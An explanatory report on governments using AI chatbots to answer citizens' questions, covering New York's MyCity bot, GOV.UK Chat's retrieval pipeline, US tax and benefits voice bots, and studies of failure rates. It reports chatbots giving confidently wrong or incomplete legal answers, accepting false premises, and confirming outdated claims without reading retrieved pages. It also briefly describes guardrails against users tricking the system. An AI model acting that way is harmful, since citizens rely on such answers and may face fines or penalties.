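# AI Systems as Intermediaries Between Governments and Citizens

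## What does it mean for AI to stand between a government and its citizens?

Governments have to tell citizens what the law requires of them, which benefits they can claim and how to renew a passport. Officials have long done this at counters and by telephone, and later through websites. Governments now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), most often a chatbot. Britain has put one in the app of its national website, GOV.UK. In the United States, the White House launched America.gov, a site that opens with a chat box, in September 2026. Scribner (2026) writes in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* that the site puts generative AI "directly between Americans and federal information". An AI system in that position is an intermediary. Citizens read what it produces and may never see the statute, web page or official behind it.

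The New York City Council banned cash-free shops in 2020. Suppose a shop owner asks the city's official chatbot whether she may refuse cash, and it incorrectly answers that she may because no regulation requires businesses to accept it. If she then stops accepting cash, the city can fine her up to $1,000 for the first refusal and $1,500 for each one after that, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Guidance for Food Stores and Retail Establishments* (2026).

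The owner is invented, but reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, did get this reply in early 2024 from the city's own chatbot for businesses, part of a wider online-services project called MyCity (*Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*). The city had taken the chatbot down by February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It is hard to know whether any real shopkeeper acted on the answer. The case is awkward because the same city government enforced the ban and ran the chatbot that got it wrong.

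### Four forms of intermediary

The simplest form is the scripted chatbot, which matches a question to an answer that someone wrote in advance. Atlanta runs one for its 311 service, through which residents report potholes and missed garbage collections. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, interviewed 16 people and read 144 survey comments about it. The chatbot recognised only terms already in its database, so users had to guess the right keyword. One resident with a sidewalk problem had to call it a street problem before the system would open a case. However, officials can read every possible answer before anyone asks a question. Some chatbots use AI to interpret the question, but they still count as scripted if a person wrote the answers.

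A generative chatbot composes each reply afresh instead of drawing on a stock of prewritten answers. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and writes answers by predicting likely words. This lets it handle a question in almost any phrasing and fit the reply to the asker's circumstances. America.gov and GOV.UK Chat both work this way. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes GOV.UK Chat as a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, meaning that it first finds relevant documents and then has an LLM answer from them.

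An official feed is a stream of news or messages that a government selects and sends to the public through its own app or site, without anyone having to ask a question. When it launched its app in March 2026, the White House (2026) promised breaking-news alerts, live streams and "unfiltered, real-time updates straight from the source". A feed need not use AI, since staff can pick the items by hand. It belongs with chatbots here because both let a government reach people through software it controls, without an outside reporter or editor in between. A feed and a chatbot can also share an app. GOV.UK Chat is part of an app that aims to make dealings with government "more personalised and proactive", according to Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025).

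People also ask commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about government. About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025), from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, estimates that 3.4 million ChatGPT sessions in 2025 involved the department's content. Britain's Department for Education found that its pages appeared more often in AI-assisted search while visits to them flattened or fell. Its staff concluded in *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026) that more people were getting their answers without reaching the official service. Official chatbots can be small by comparison; Atlanta's handled 2.58% of the city's 311 requests in 2024.

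A government neither runs nor instructs a commercial assistant, so the company is responsible for what the assistant says. But the assistant's answers often draw on government pages, so officials still need to keep those pages up to date. The Department for Business and Trade plans to unpublish more of its outdated pages so that AI systems stop repeating them (*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, 2026).

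### From scripted assistants to language models

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "citizen queries" for questions people ask about how government policies and services affect their own lives. According to the paper, people once took such questions to advice bureaus, in person or by telephone. During the 2000s, the "e-government" movement shifted them to search engines and official websites. In 2012, Britain combined its separate departmental sites into GOV.UK.

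Governments then added scripted assistants to their websites. Latvia built one for registering a company, Finland one for immigration and Queensland one for disputes between neighbours. In the United States, almost a dozen federal agencies adopted or piloted automated tools for explaining the law in the three years to mid-2022, according to *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The immigration service had a chatbot named Emma, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had an Interactive Tax Assistant that led taxpayers through a series of questions. Federal agencies now use such tools to answer tens of millions of legal inquiries a year, according to *Automating Federal Agencies*, by the law professors Blank and Osofsky. Gizmodo reported that none of the chatbots Osofsky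 examined in 2022 used generative AI.

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and New York launched its LLM chatbot in October 2023. But Atlanta introduced a keyword-matching chatbot the same year, and Los Angeles kept to chatbots with closely curated content and no LLM, as its chief information officer told Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*. The larger national launches came in 2026. In May, the Government Digital Service said it was beginning to open GOV.UK Chat more widely. In August, Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information, which its developers said would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). America.gov followed at the end of September, with a promise to turn "29,000 websites into one".

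### Explaining the law and deciding a case

When a tax authority assesses what someone owes, or a benefits office grants or refuses a claim, it makes a decision that changes that person's legal position, and the person can usually challenge it. When a government explains how the tax works or who can claim the benefit, it gives official guidance, which describes the law to the public but is not itself the law. A fine for refusing cash would be a decision. The chatbot's answer that a shop could go cash-free was wrong guidance, and it did not make doing so legal. The subject here is explaining and informing. Systems that score benefit claims or pick tax returns for audit raise separate questions.

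An automated reply looks like a legal ruling, and lawyers can tell the difference more easily than users can. Users often enter facts about their own situation, and the Administrative Conference warned that they may then assume the reply accounts for all of those facts, which it may not. A taxpayer who reads that she can deduct an expense will probably deduct it, and if the IRS later disagrees, she may owe both the tax and a penalty. Yet Blank and Osofsky found in interviews that the staff who ran the federal tools tended to believe they were not offering "law". The two professors partly blame administrative law, which sets procedures for formal rules but "lacks a meaningful way even to categorize" statements of this kind.

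New features will make it even harder for users to tell information from an official decision. Atlanta's chatbot already opens cases as well as giving information. According to America.gov, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals in one place by early 2027. Filing an application doesn't decide it, but a user who reads that she qualifies and then applies on the same screen could understandably think the matter is settled.

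### What a composed answer changes

New York's guidance on cash is a good example of how a government ordinarily explains a rule. It is dated 22 May 2026 and names the commissioner responsible. In it, the department rejects earlier interpretations that may have treated some app-based sales as exempt from the ban on refusing cash. A coffee shop that makes customers on its premises pay through an app is therefore breaking the law. Any shopkeeper, lawyer or journalist can read the same two pages, see what changed and object.

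A generative chatbot offers little of this. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers. When one reporter at The Markup asked New York's chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, it correctly answered yes, but ten colleagues asked the same question and were all told no. Officials have approved, at most, the documents the system draws on and the instructions it runs under, not the answers it generates. Often no public copy of the exchange remains. Any expert can spot a mistake on a public web page, but a chatbot's answer may survive only in the user's browser or the operator's logs, where nobody else will come across it. Majithia and colleagues expect the harm from wrong answers to be "likely invisible" to the person who trusted them.

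Readers also lose a way to check information for themselves. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that a search engine returns ranked links that a person can inspect, while an LLM composes a single answer whose origins are harder to see. Links beneath the answer help if people follow them.

The remedies that suited scripted tools do not work as well for generative chatbots. In 2022 the Administrative Conference recommended that agencies publish the full list of questions and programmed responses, but a generative chatbot has no such list. The Conference also wanted users to be able to get a dated, time-stamped record of their own exchange. Agencies can still provide this record, and it would help someone in a dispute, but it does not show the public what other users are being told.

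A fair comparison is with real web pages, which go out of date and which many people struggle to find or apply to themselves. Lawyers did not always help build or check the older federal tools either, according to Blank and Osofsky. Telephone helplines have the same weaknesses as a generative chatbot, since two clerks may disagree and the caller has nothing in writing. The difference is mostly scale, because a confused clerk misleads only the callers who reach that desk, while a fault in a national chatbot can affect everyone who asks. The chatbot's answer also comes in fluent writing under the government's name, which matters because people give government "a different level of trust", as the information scientist Jevin West told Offenhartz.

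### Accuracy, disclosure and balance

A government that speaks through such systems has at least three duties to the public, regardless of how far the law enforces them.

Accuracy means that the answer states the law and the facts correctly, including any relevant exceptions. The short answer to the shop owner is no, but the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* explains that a business may refuse cash if it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card. A business may also refuse cash for telephone, mail or internet sales, unless the transaction takes place in the store. An answer that left out these exceptions would mislead some readers. A correct answer can also become outdated. A reply that called the app-only coffee shop exempt might have matched the official reading in April 2026, but it was wrong by June.

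Disclosure means telling people that a program wrote the answer, who runs the program, which documents the answer is based on, and whether the government will stand by it. American agencies generally hold that users cannot rely on automated guidance, and the Administrative Conference of the United States asked them to say so prominently. Disclosure is often partial. Scribner found that America.gov names its operator and links to its sources but does not prominently identify the AI models that write the answers.

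Balance means not using public resources to favor one party. Taxpayers of every persuasion pay for the app, the staff and the official name, so none of these should be used as a campaign tool. Balance is the hardest of the three to define, because an elected government is entitled to announce its policies and argue for them. The Washington Post's *On the White House's news app, Trump is always winning* reports that the app's top stories celebrated the president's "policy wins" and tracked the falling price of eggs. A feed like that could be one-sided even if every item in it were true, because selection matters as much as wording. A chatbot can be slanted in less visible ways, through the questions it declines or the sources it draws on.

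Iceland has tried to deal with the problem by limiting ministers' influence. Before its referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the European Union, the state helped pay for a public question-and-answer service on the subject. The University of Iceland runs the service, and Einarsson and colleagues describe it as editorially independent, meaning that the government of the day does not steer its answers.

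## Which governments use chatbots, and what do they replace?

Iceland's service covers one political question. Most official chatbots deal with routine business such as tax refunds, pensions and potholes. Both national and local governments run them. Norway, for example, has a municipal chatbot called Kommune-Kari.

Some of these systems are voice bots, chatbots that callers speak to by telephone. Two American agencies take tens of millions of calls this way. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, has a voice bot that responds to 74 common questions, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's own Office of the Inspector General. The IRS had 11 voice bots and two text chatbots in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which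 audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Place | Service | Start | Technology | Task | Use or status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Social Security phone bot | On a platform in use since August 2024 | Responses to 74 common questions | Benefit information | About 2.9 million calls a month to all phone automation, fiscal 2025 | SSA Office of the Inspector General |
| United States | IRS bots | In use by the 2024 filing season | 11 voice bots, two chatbots | Tax questions | Nearly 25 million sessions, 2025 filing season | GAO |
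| United States | America.gov | September 2026 | LLM | Federal information | Open to the public | Scribner |
| Atlanta | 311 chatbot | 2023 | Keyword matching | City information, reporting problems | 1,069 cases a month, 2024 | Zhou and colleagues |
| New York City | MyCity chatbot | October 2023 | LLM | Rules for businesses | Taken down by February 2026 | The Markup |
| Britain | GOV.UK Chat | Wider opening from May 2026 | LLM with RAG | Government guidance | In the GOV.UK app | Government Digital Service |
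| Singapore | Official information chatbot | Beta test, August 2026 | – | Official information | In testing | CNA |

The usage figures are all American, so they cannot show how heavily people elsewhere use their governments' chatbots.

### What the American figures count

The IRS told GAO that its bots had over 5 million sessions in the 2024 filing season and nearly 25 million in the 2025 season. Most of these sessions appear to be phone calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS, reports 26.6 million calls to voice bots in the 2025 season and 27.6 million in 2026.

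A session counts as a contact even if the bot doesn't complete the call. In 2026 the IRS counted 17% of voice bot calls, about 4.7 million, as completed by the bot. Another 46% of callers transferred to staff, and about 14% hung up. The fivefold growth between 2024 and 2025 is also uncertain, because the IRS moved to a new phone system that counts automated answers differently. Its officials told GAO that the number of calls answered by automation before 2025 is not comparable with later years.

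Social Security's automated phone service grew even faster. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, or roughly 35 million over the year. The agency served 68 million callers that year, 65% more than the year before. By rough arithmetic, automation accounts for the whole increase, and employees served somewhat fewer people than in 2024. But the inspector general did not audit the 2024 figures. Also, until April 2025 the agency counted the automated system's responses instead of calls, so some earlier monthly totals may be too high.

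*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI search tools answer civic questions, reports that chatbots at the IRS, Social Security and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have handled over 70 million interactions. For the first two agencies, it cites GAO and the Social Security inspector general, whose figures for 2025 come to about 60 million. That sum adds IRS sessions over one filing season to Social Security calls over a full year. It is a fair indication of how often people encounter these systems, but it doesn't measure how many people got what they needed.

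### Which of the hoped-for gains has anyone measured?

Governments hope that chatbots will reduce calls to busy staff, work at all hours, explain rules in plain language and serve people in more languages. Longer hours are the easiest gain to confirm. Social Security's automated services generally run around the clock, while its phone staff work from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays. The American audits count calls and minutes, but not whether callers understood the answer or could get it in their own language. GAO also found that the IRS's inventory of 126 AI projects lacked information on how over a quarter of them were supposed to benefit the agency.

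The agencies have measured waiting times closely. In October 2026, the Social Security Administration announced that its average speed of answer for the fiscal year was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, and that call routing and voice recognition were handling 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026)).

"Speed of answer" understates how long callers wait, though, because the agency records a wait of zero when a caller accepts the first offer of a callback. In September 2025 the official average was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, told AARP that the figure mostly reflects how long callers take to choose between self-service and a live agent.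 About 25 million calls that year ended without any service.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for the audit, accused the agency's commissioner of lying about waits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The inspector general found that the published numbers were accurate by the agency's definition. Waits on hold also fell, from 51 minutes in October 2024 to 19 in September 2025, and waits for a callback fell from 1 hour 49 minutes to 1 hour 2 minutes.

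It is much harder to say how much of this the bot achieved. The inspector general credited both the new phone platform, which includes the bot, and a change in staffing. The number of employees available for the national line had dropped 13% by June 2025, from about 4,700 to just over 4,000. In July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office workers a day onto the phones, and the average speed of answer improved from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025) reported that the agency was reassigning these workers quietly while its commissioner praised the automated service.

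Those workers do no field office work on the days they answer the national line, so service may have worsened for people who visit in person. Managers said they had found no major problems at the field offices, but the inspector general did not check.

The agency's satisfaction survey also doesn't measure whether the bot helps, because it excludes callers who deal only with the automated service. The agency collects those callers' views through a general form on its website. Among people who did answer the survey, 87% said their issue was resolved on first contact. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) reported that 90% of calls could now be resolved by self-service or callbacks, but that figure combines people the automated service helped with people an employee called back.

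John McGing, a former Social Security employee, rang on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving him stock answers to general questions, and pressing keys did nothing, he told KFF Health News. He reached an agent only after the bot seemed to malfunction. A list of 74 common questions will suit many callers, but it is little use to someone with an unusual problem. The IRS has had similar trouble with text chat, where an inspector general found dozens of gaps in what its debt-collection chatbot could answer, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

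### The 2026 tax season

The IRS is a good test case for what happens to human service as chatbots spread. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports that on the agency's main customer service lines, staff answered about 2 million fewer calls during the 2026 filing season than in 2025, and the average wait rose from 3 minutes to 8. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that time on hold across all IRS phone lines rose from 8 minutes to 14.

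The unit that answers phones and letters had 19,437 staff at the end of the season, 16% fewer than the 23,174 it had a year earlier. The evidence points to causes other than chatbots. Most of those who left in 2025 had accepted offers of deferred resignation or early retirement. The Treasury then approved new hiring four months later than usual. Only 524 of the new recruits were fully trained to handle both phones and letters by mid-February, and the unit had filled only 64% of its approved posts by late March.

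The IRS also lowered its target for answering callers who wanted to speak to a person from 85% to 70%, so that staff could spend more time on letters. Unanswered correspondence fell from 7.6 million items to 6.8 million. Officials told GAO that waits grew longer because the IRS answered a smaller share of calls and had fewer people on the phones, neither of which involves a chatbot.

Automation answered 41% of the calls that got through in 2026, up from 34% in 2025, mainly because staff answered fewer calls. The number of automated answers rose only from 4.5 million to 4.8 million. If staff had answered as many calls as they did in 2025, the automated share would have been about 35%.

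The cuts also affected the IRS's AI teams. Between January and May 2025, its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. Officials still planned to use more AI, so automation may have been part of the reason for reducing the workforce. But if the IRS had been carefully replacing clerks with bots, it would presumably have kept the employees who build them.

Taxpayers did turn to other kinds of self-service. The IRS received 11% fewer calls than in 2025, and officials thought better online tools and faster handling of letters might explain the drop. Its "Where's My Refund?" tool had 346 million visits during the season, up 9%. A status page like this can answer a simple question without a phone call or a chatbot.

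Taxpayers who still needed to speak to a person often could not get through. Staff answered only 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the line for taxpayers who must prove their identity before they can get their refunds. On the line for people who owe money or want a payment plan, staff answered 31% of calls, after an average of 45 minutes on hold. The Taxpayer Advocate Service notes that poor, elderly and rural taxpayers, and those with limited English, depend most on the telephone.

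Visiting an office became harder too. The IRS had 42 fully staffed walk-in centers at the end of the season, down from 102 a year earlier, and had closed ten permanently. The centers served 626,000 people, down 16%. Officials attributed the drop to fewer open locations and lower demand, which are hard to separate because people may stop asking for appointments they cannot get.

Bots cannot easily fill these gaps, because 46% of voice bot callers transfer to staff. A shortage of staff therefore makes the bot less useful as well. Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, wants a tax agency that is "digital-first, but not digital-only", which seems right given these numbers.

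### What Atlanta's residents wanted

We can learn little from call statistics about what people want from a chatbot. To find out, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 11 Atlanta residents, four community leaders and one government official about the city's 311 chatbot, for about an hour each. The participants first tried the chatbot while thinking aloud, then described their experience and reacted to five ideas for new features, such as warnings about road closures. The researchers later checked their conclusions with the four community leaders.

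They also read the comments users left in the city's own survey between January 2023 and April 2024. The group interviewed was small, and most of its members were already interested in civic affairs. Some came through neighborhood planning meetings. Their complaints about how the chatbot worked are probably more representative than their enthusiasm for community features.

Users most wanted the chatbot to understand them, but it made them choose from long lists, often over several rounds, and start again after a mistake. "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" one wrote. Everyone interviewed was confused when it asked which city they were in. They typed "Atlanta", which can mean either the city or a metropolitan area with 140 municipalities, but the chatbot can act only for the city. An LLM would still need to know where the city government's responsibilities end.

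Participants also wanted precise, current answers and a way to reach a person when the chatbot failed. One asked how to get a business license, a process that had changed in recent years, but received a link to general information, gave up and called 311. Another suggested letting a live agent take over within the chat so that people would not have to start again by phone.

Few of the proposed remedies involved making the chatbot friendlier. Some participants missed the sympathy of a human clerk, but one said, "I appreciate that it's a computer," and would call 311 if they wanted to talk to someone. Several liked the idea of seeing how many neighbors had reported the same leak or pothole. A resident who learns that a problem affects the whole street might take it to a council member, and officials could spot shared problems without waiting for the monthly meeting.

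The city's chatbot remained a minor channel for 311 requests. Its share rose by less than one percentage point between 2023 and 2024, so it had replaced very little of the telephone service by then.

### From answering questions to handling requests

Some automated services already do more than explain. Social Security's phone system lets callers get proof of their benefits or order a replacement Medicare card without speaking to an employee. IRS voice bots can tell people the status of their return and book appointments at walk-in centers. The forms and renewals planned for America.gov would go much further.

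Automation could save people the most trouble by carrying out their requests, since people who are only told how to replace a card still have to do it themselves. This also introduces a different risk, because people may think a mishandled request has gone through, whereas those who get a poor explanation can look for a better one.

Atlanta's chatbot tells users only whether a case is open or closed, while the people interviewed wanted to know which department had it, how far the work had progressed and when it would be finished. According to the official in the study, the city's system automatically closes cases reported through the chatbot after a preset deadline, even if nobody has dealt with them. When one participant gave the chatbot a case number, it could not find the case, but a 311 representative found it by phone and explained its status.

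## How does a government chatbot produce an answer, and where does it go wrong?

In May 2026 a tester from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people on low incomes, told GOV.UK Chat that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to "give you back my heating payment". It replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." As LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out, this could be wrong, because the duty to repay depends on whether someone's total taxable income is over £35,000, and many pensioners have income besides their pension. The chatbot went on to suggest checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but a reader in a hurry may not read that far.

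LITRG saw only the answer, but official documents describe the steps behind it in some detail. We can therefore follow the question through the system and look for where errors could occur.

### From the question to the official page

The fullest public account is *GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025. It describes a version that up to 2,000 people tested, so some details may have changed. Software first scans the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects any question that contains one. The filter treats any string of 16 digits as a card number, so it would presumably also reject a question containing a 16-digit reference number. According to the technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, an LLM then checks whether the user is trying to trick the system into breaking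 its rules. The pension question passes both checks.

Next, an LLM sorts the message by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer. Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* warns that a chatbot that answers straight away may misread what the person needs. The service's staff looked at 200 real exchanges and found at least eight ways the chatbot could help more by first establishing what the user wanted. In this case, it could have asked, "Do you have any other income?"

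Many systems also reword the question before searching. A follow-up such as "how much does it cost?" is useless as a search unless the software adds the service the user asked about earlier. Rewording can also remove words that mislead the search. Cruz Degante (2026), in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, describes the assistant he designed for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. When someone writes "I am a woman and I want to register my trademark", the first four words tend to steer the search towards welfare programs, so the software deletes them. It keeps them if the rest of the question mentions something like a scholarship or a disability, because they might then affect whether the user qualifies.

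The system also has to prepare the official pages in advance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and a filter that removes documents likely to contain personal data leaves about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, or "chunks". Each chunk keeps its headings, so that a sentence about a deadline stays attached to the benefit it concerns. A rule may still end up in one chunk and its exception in another. Tlaxcala avoids this by storing each of its 1,143 procedures whole, which is easier with short records than with a long tax guide.

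Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, GOV.UK sends the new version to the chatbot's index. This keeps the index consistent with the website, but if a department hasn't updated an old page, the index will contain the same outdated information. The chatbot "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK", according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025).

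To find the relevant chunks, the system uses a separate model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The model also converts the question into an embedding, and the search looks for the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Tlaxcala's system uses 1,024 numbers for each record. The invented example below uses three and labels each one, though the numbers in real embeddings have no such neat labels.

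| Text | Heating payments | Income and tax | Passports | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pensioner's question | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Current page on repaying the winter fuel payment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Page on how much the payment is worth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Page on renewing a passport | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outdated page on repaying the payment | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |

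To compare two texts, the computer multiplies their numbers in each column and adds up the results. For the current page on repayment, that gives (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96. Because every list in the table has the same overall length, a score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means the texts have nothing in common. This is why the tester could write "heating payment" and still reach guidance on the "winter fuel payment".

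The outdated page comes first in the table because similarity measures what a page is about, not whether it is still true. The Government Digital Service therefore adjusts the ranking using information about each document, such as its type, to favor more current and relevant pages.

A page from the wrong authority can score highly for the same reason. In Tlaxcala, 12.63% of 380 real queries concerned federal or municipal services that the state does not run. The assistant declines to answer when it finds terms that indicate such a request. Portugal's national assistant, which also uses RAG, covers more than 2,300 services from the country's entire public administration, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). That should leave fewer questions outside its scope.

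Wrong answers are harder to catch when they are almost right. A chatbot can repeat a source accurately and still answer the question wrongly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. One question was based on a Hindi article that gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. The chatbots instead used English sources, which gave 10–12%.

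### From the page to the answer

The system then passes the best chunks to the LLM along with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In GOV.UK Chat, the instructions are to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to disregard what the model learned in training.

Models that can look up current information still sometimes give outdated answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. Asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model with web search, ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, which was five months out of date. Supplying the right page greatly reduced such errors but did not always prevent them. One model endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself and none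 when the page was in its prompt. A smaller model still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page supplied, down from 16. In some of the smaller model's failures, the current answer ranked higher than the old one until the final stages of the model's internal calculations.

In the pensioner's case, by contrast, the search evidently worked, because the reply linked to the correct guidance and mentioned the threshold. The model seems to have compared £33,000 with £35,000 and concluded that no repayment was due. The guidance did not support that conclusion, and the model had no information about the person's other income.

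An answer can also leave out the most important rule. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said it would not, and didn't explain that the tax system generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due. We can't tell from outside whether the search failed to find that rule or the model left it out. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that incomplete answers are a common fault even in the government's own tests, which put accuracy at 90%.

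Sometimes the user's question contains the error. Suppose the pensioner had asked how to repay the money because their income was over "the £30,000 limit". The chatbot might explain how to repay without mentioning that the limit is £35,000. Suzgun and colleagues tested for this weakness by changing small details in questions about real events. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on sound questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the worst accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

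GOV.UK Chat makes another LLM call to check each reply against a numbered list of rules before the user sees it. According to *Output guardrails* (2024), developers added this check in 2024 after testers trying to make the system misbehave exposed problems that better prompts could not fix. The rules cover personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, among other things. The full list is private, but the published examples concern the kind of material in an answer, so a wrong inference about a pension could pass all of them.

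Tlaxcala's assistant uses a narrower check that is easier to verify. It answers 89% of queries with fixed templates, and an LLM writes the rest. Ordinary software then checks that every fee in the LLM's answers also appears in the official record. Auditors found no invented amounts in 40 LLM-written answers, but with such a small sample, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%. This check would not have caught the pension error either, because £35,000 was the right figure.

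Finally, the chatbot adds links to the pages it used. The government's user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, tells people to double-check answers, which they can do by following the links. But a link does not prove that an answer is right. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted those answers.

### Which step fails most often?

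CIVI, a September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, provides the best measurement. It tested general AI models that search the open web, not official chatbots, but both produce answers through many of the same steps.

Three people with public-sector experience chose 576 official web pages from the United States, Canada and Australia. They split the pages equally among federal, state or provincial, and local government, and among four subjects: public order and safety, economic affairs, health, and social protection. An LLM wrote questions from these pages. Two researchers checked every question and kept 4,097.

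Each question had eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scored only if it picked exactly the right set. Eight options allow 255 selections, so guessing rarely works. One question was how to get a criminal history check in Australia, and the correct answer was an accredited body and an Australian police agency, with no other options selected.

The ten models could each run up to three rounds of searches and retrieve ten pages. Their accuracy ranged from 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five people using a search engine averaged 93% on a sample of 150 questions, so a careful reader could find most of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on the same sample. The five people were volunteers from the researchers' networks and had unlimited time, so they probably did better than a busy person with a phone would.

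Average accuracy fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included fewer local pages. Searching more may help some models make up for that gap. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and did slightly better on the local ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on almost every question, and its accuracy still dropped 22.5 points.

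To find out why answers were wrong, the researchers used a method called source injection. For every question a model had failed, they switched off the model's search, gave it the correct page and asked again. If the model still failed, they attributed the error to comprehension. If it succeeded, they checked the log of its first attempt to see whether it had searched and whether it had retrieved that page.

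| Failure mode | What the researchers observed | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Search bypass | The model answered without searching | 34.5% on average |
| Retrieval failure | The model searched but did not retrieve the correct page | 37.6% on average |
| Grounding failure | The model retrieved the correct page but still answered wrongly | About a quarter |
| Comprehension failure | The model answered wrongly even when given the page | 2.3–4.8%, depending on the model |

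Search bypass and retrieval failure together account for 72.1% of failures. Liu and colleagues call these failures "retrieval-bound" because the model never retrieved the correct page. Suzgun and colleagues classified errors differently but also traced just over 70% of them to retrieval.

We should be careful applying this average to a government chatbot. The figures for individual models ranged from 49% for DeepSeek V3.2, which nearly always searched, to 93% for Gemini 3 Flash, which searched on only 13.5% of questions. A RAG system that searches before every substantive answer should largely avoid search bypass. Excluding bypass cases, retrieval failures still make up about 57% of the remainder, by rough calculation.

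How a system searches also affects its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried a simple form of RAG, which searched once with the user's exact words and gave the model the top three results. It improved accuracy by less than one point over no search, while models that could choose and repeat their own searches gained ten points. The simple version searched the whole web, so this result probably understates how much RAG can help when it searches a well-kept government archive.

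The study's design partly explains the low share of comprehension failures. Every question had to be answerable from a single page, typically about 1,000 words long, and the correct answer had to rest on exact quotations from that page. The pensioner's question, by contrast, depended on a fact that no page could supply. Comprehension and inference may therefore cause more failures in real use than they did in the study.

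Exact-match scoring can also be harsh. One question asked when a child at secondary school in Australia could still qualify for a child care subsidy. The child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. Given the page, GPT-5.4 quoted both conditions correctly but selected "13–18 years and needs supervision" instead of "13 years of age or under". It scored nothing, although anyone who read its explanation would have seen the rule.

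The multiple-choice format, however, may have raised the scores. In a one-day comparison by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy fell by 16–17 points when chatbots had to answer without options. The CIVI results are also limited to questions in English and a single search provider. Developers have since replaced many of the models, so the accuracy scores are dated. The retrieval problem may last longer, since Walters and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, answered 54% of the time without opening a page.

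### A curated archive or the open web?

One response to retrieval failure is to let the chatbot search more widely. Einarsson and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this for Evrópuvefur, Iceland's question-and-answer service on the European Union, before it relaunched in 2026. They had an LLM answer 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive and once from the open web. The archive held about 670 relevant articles that experts had written and editors had approved, but nobody had updated them since 2013.

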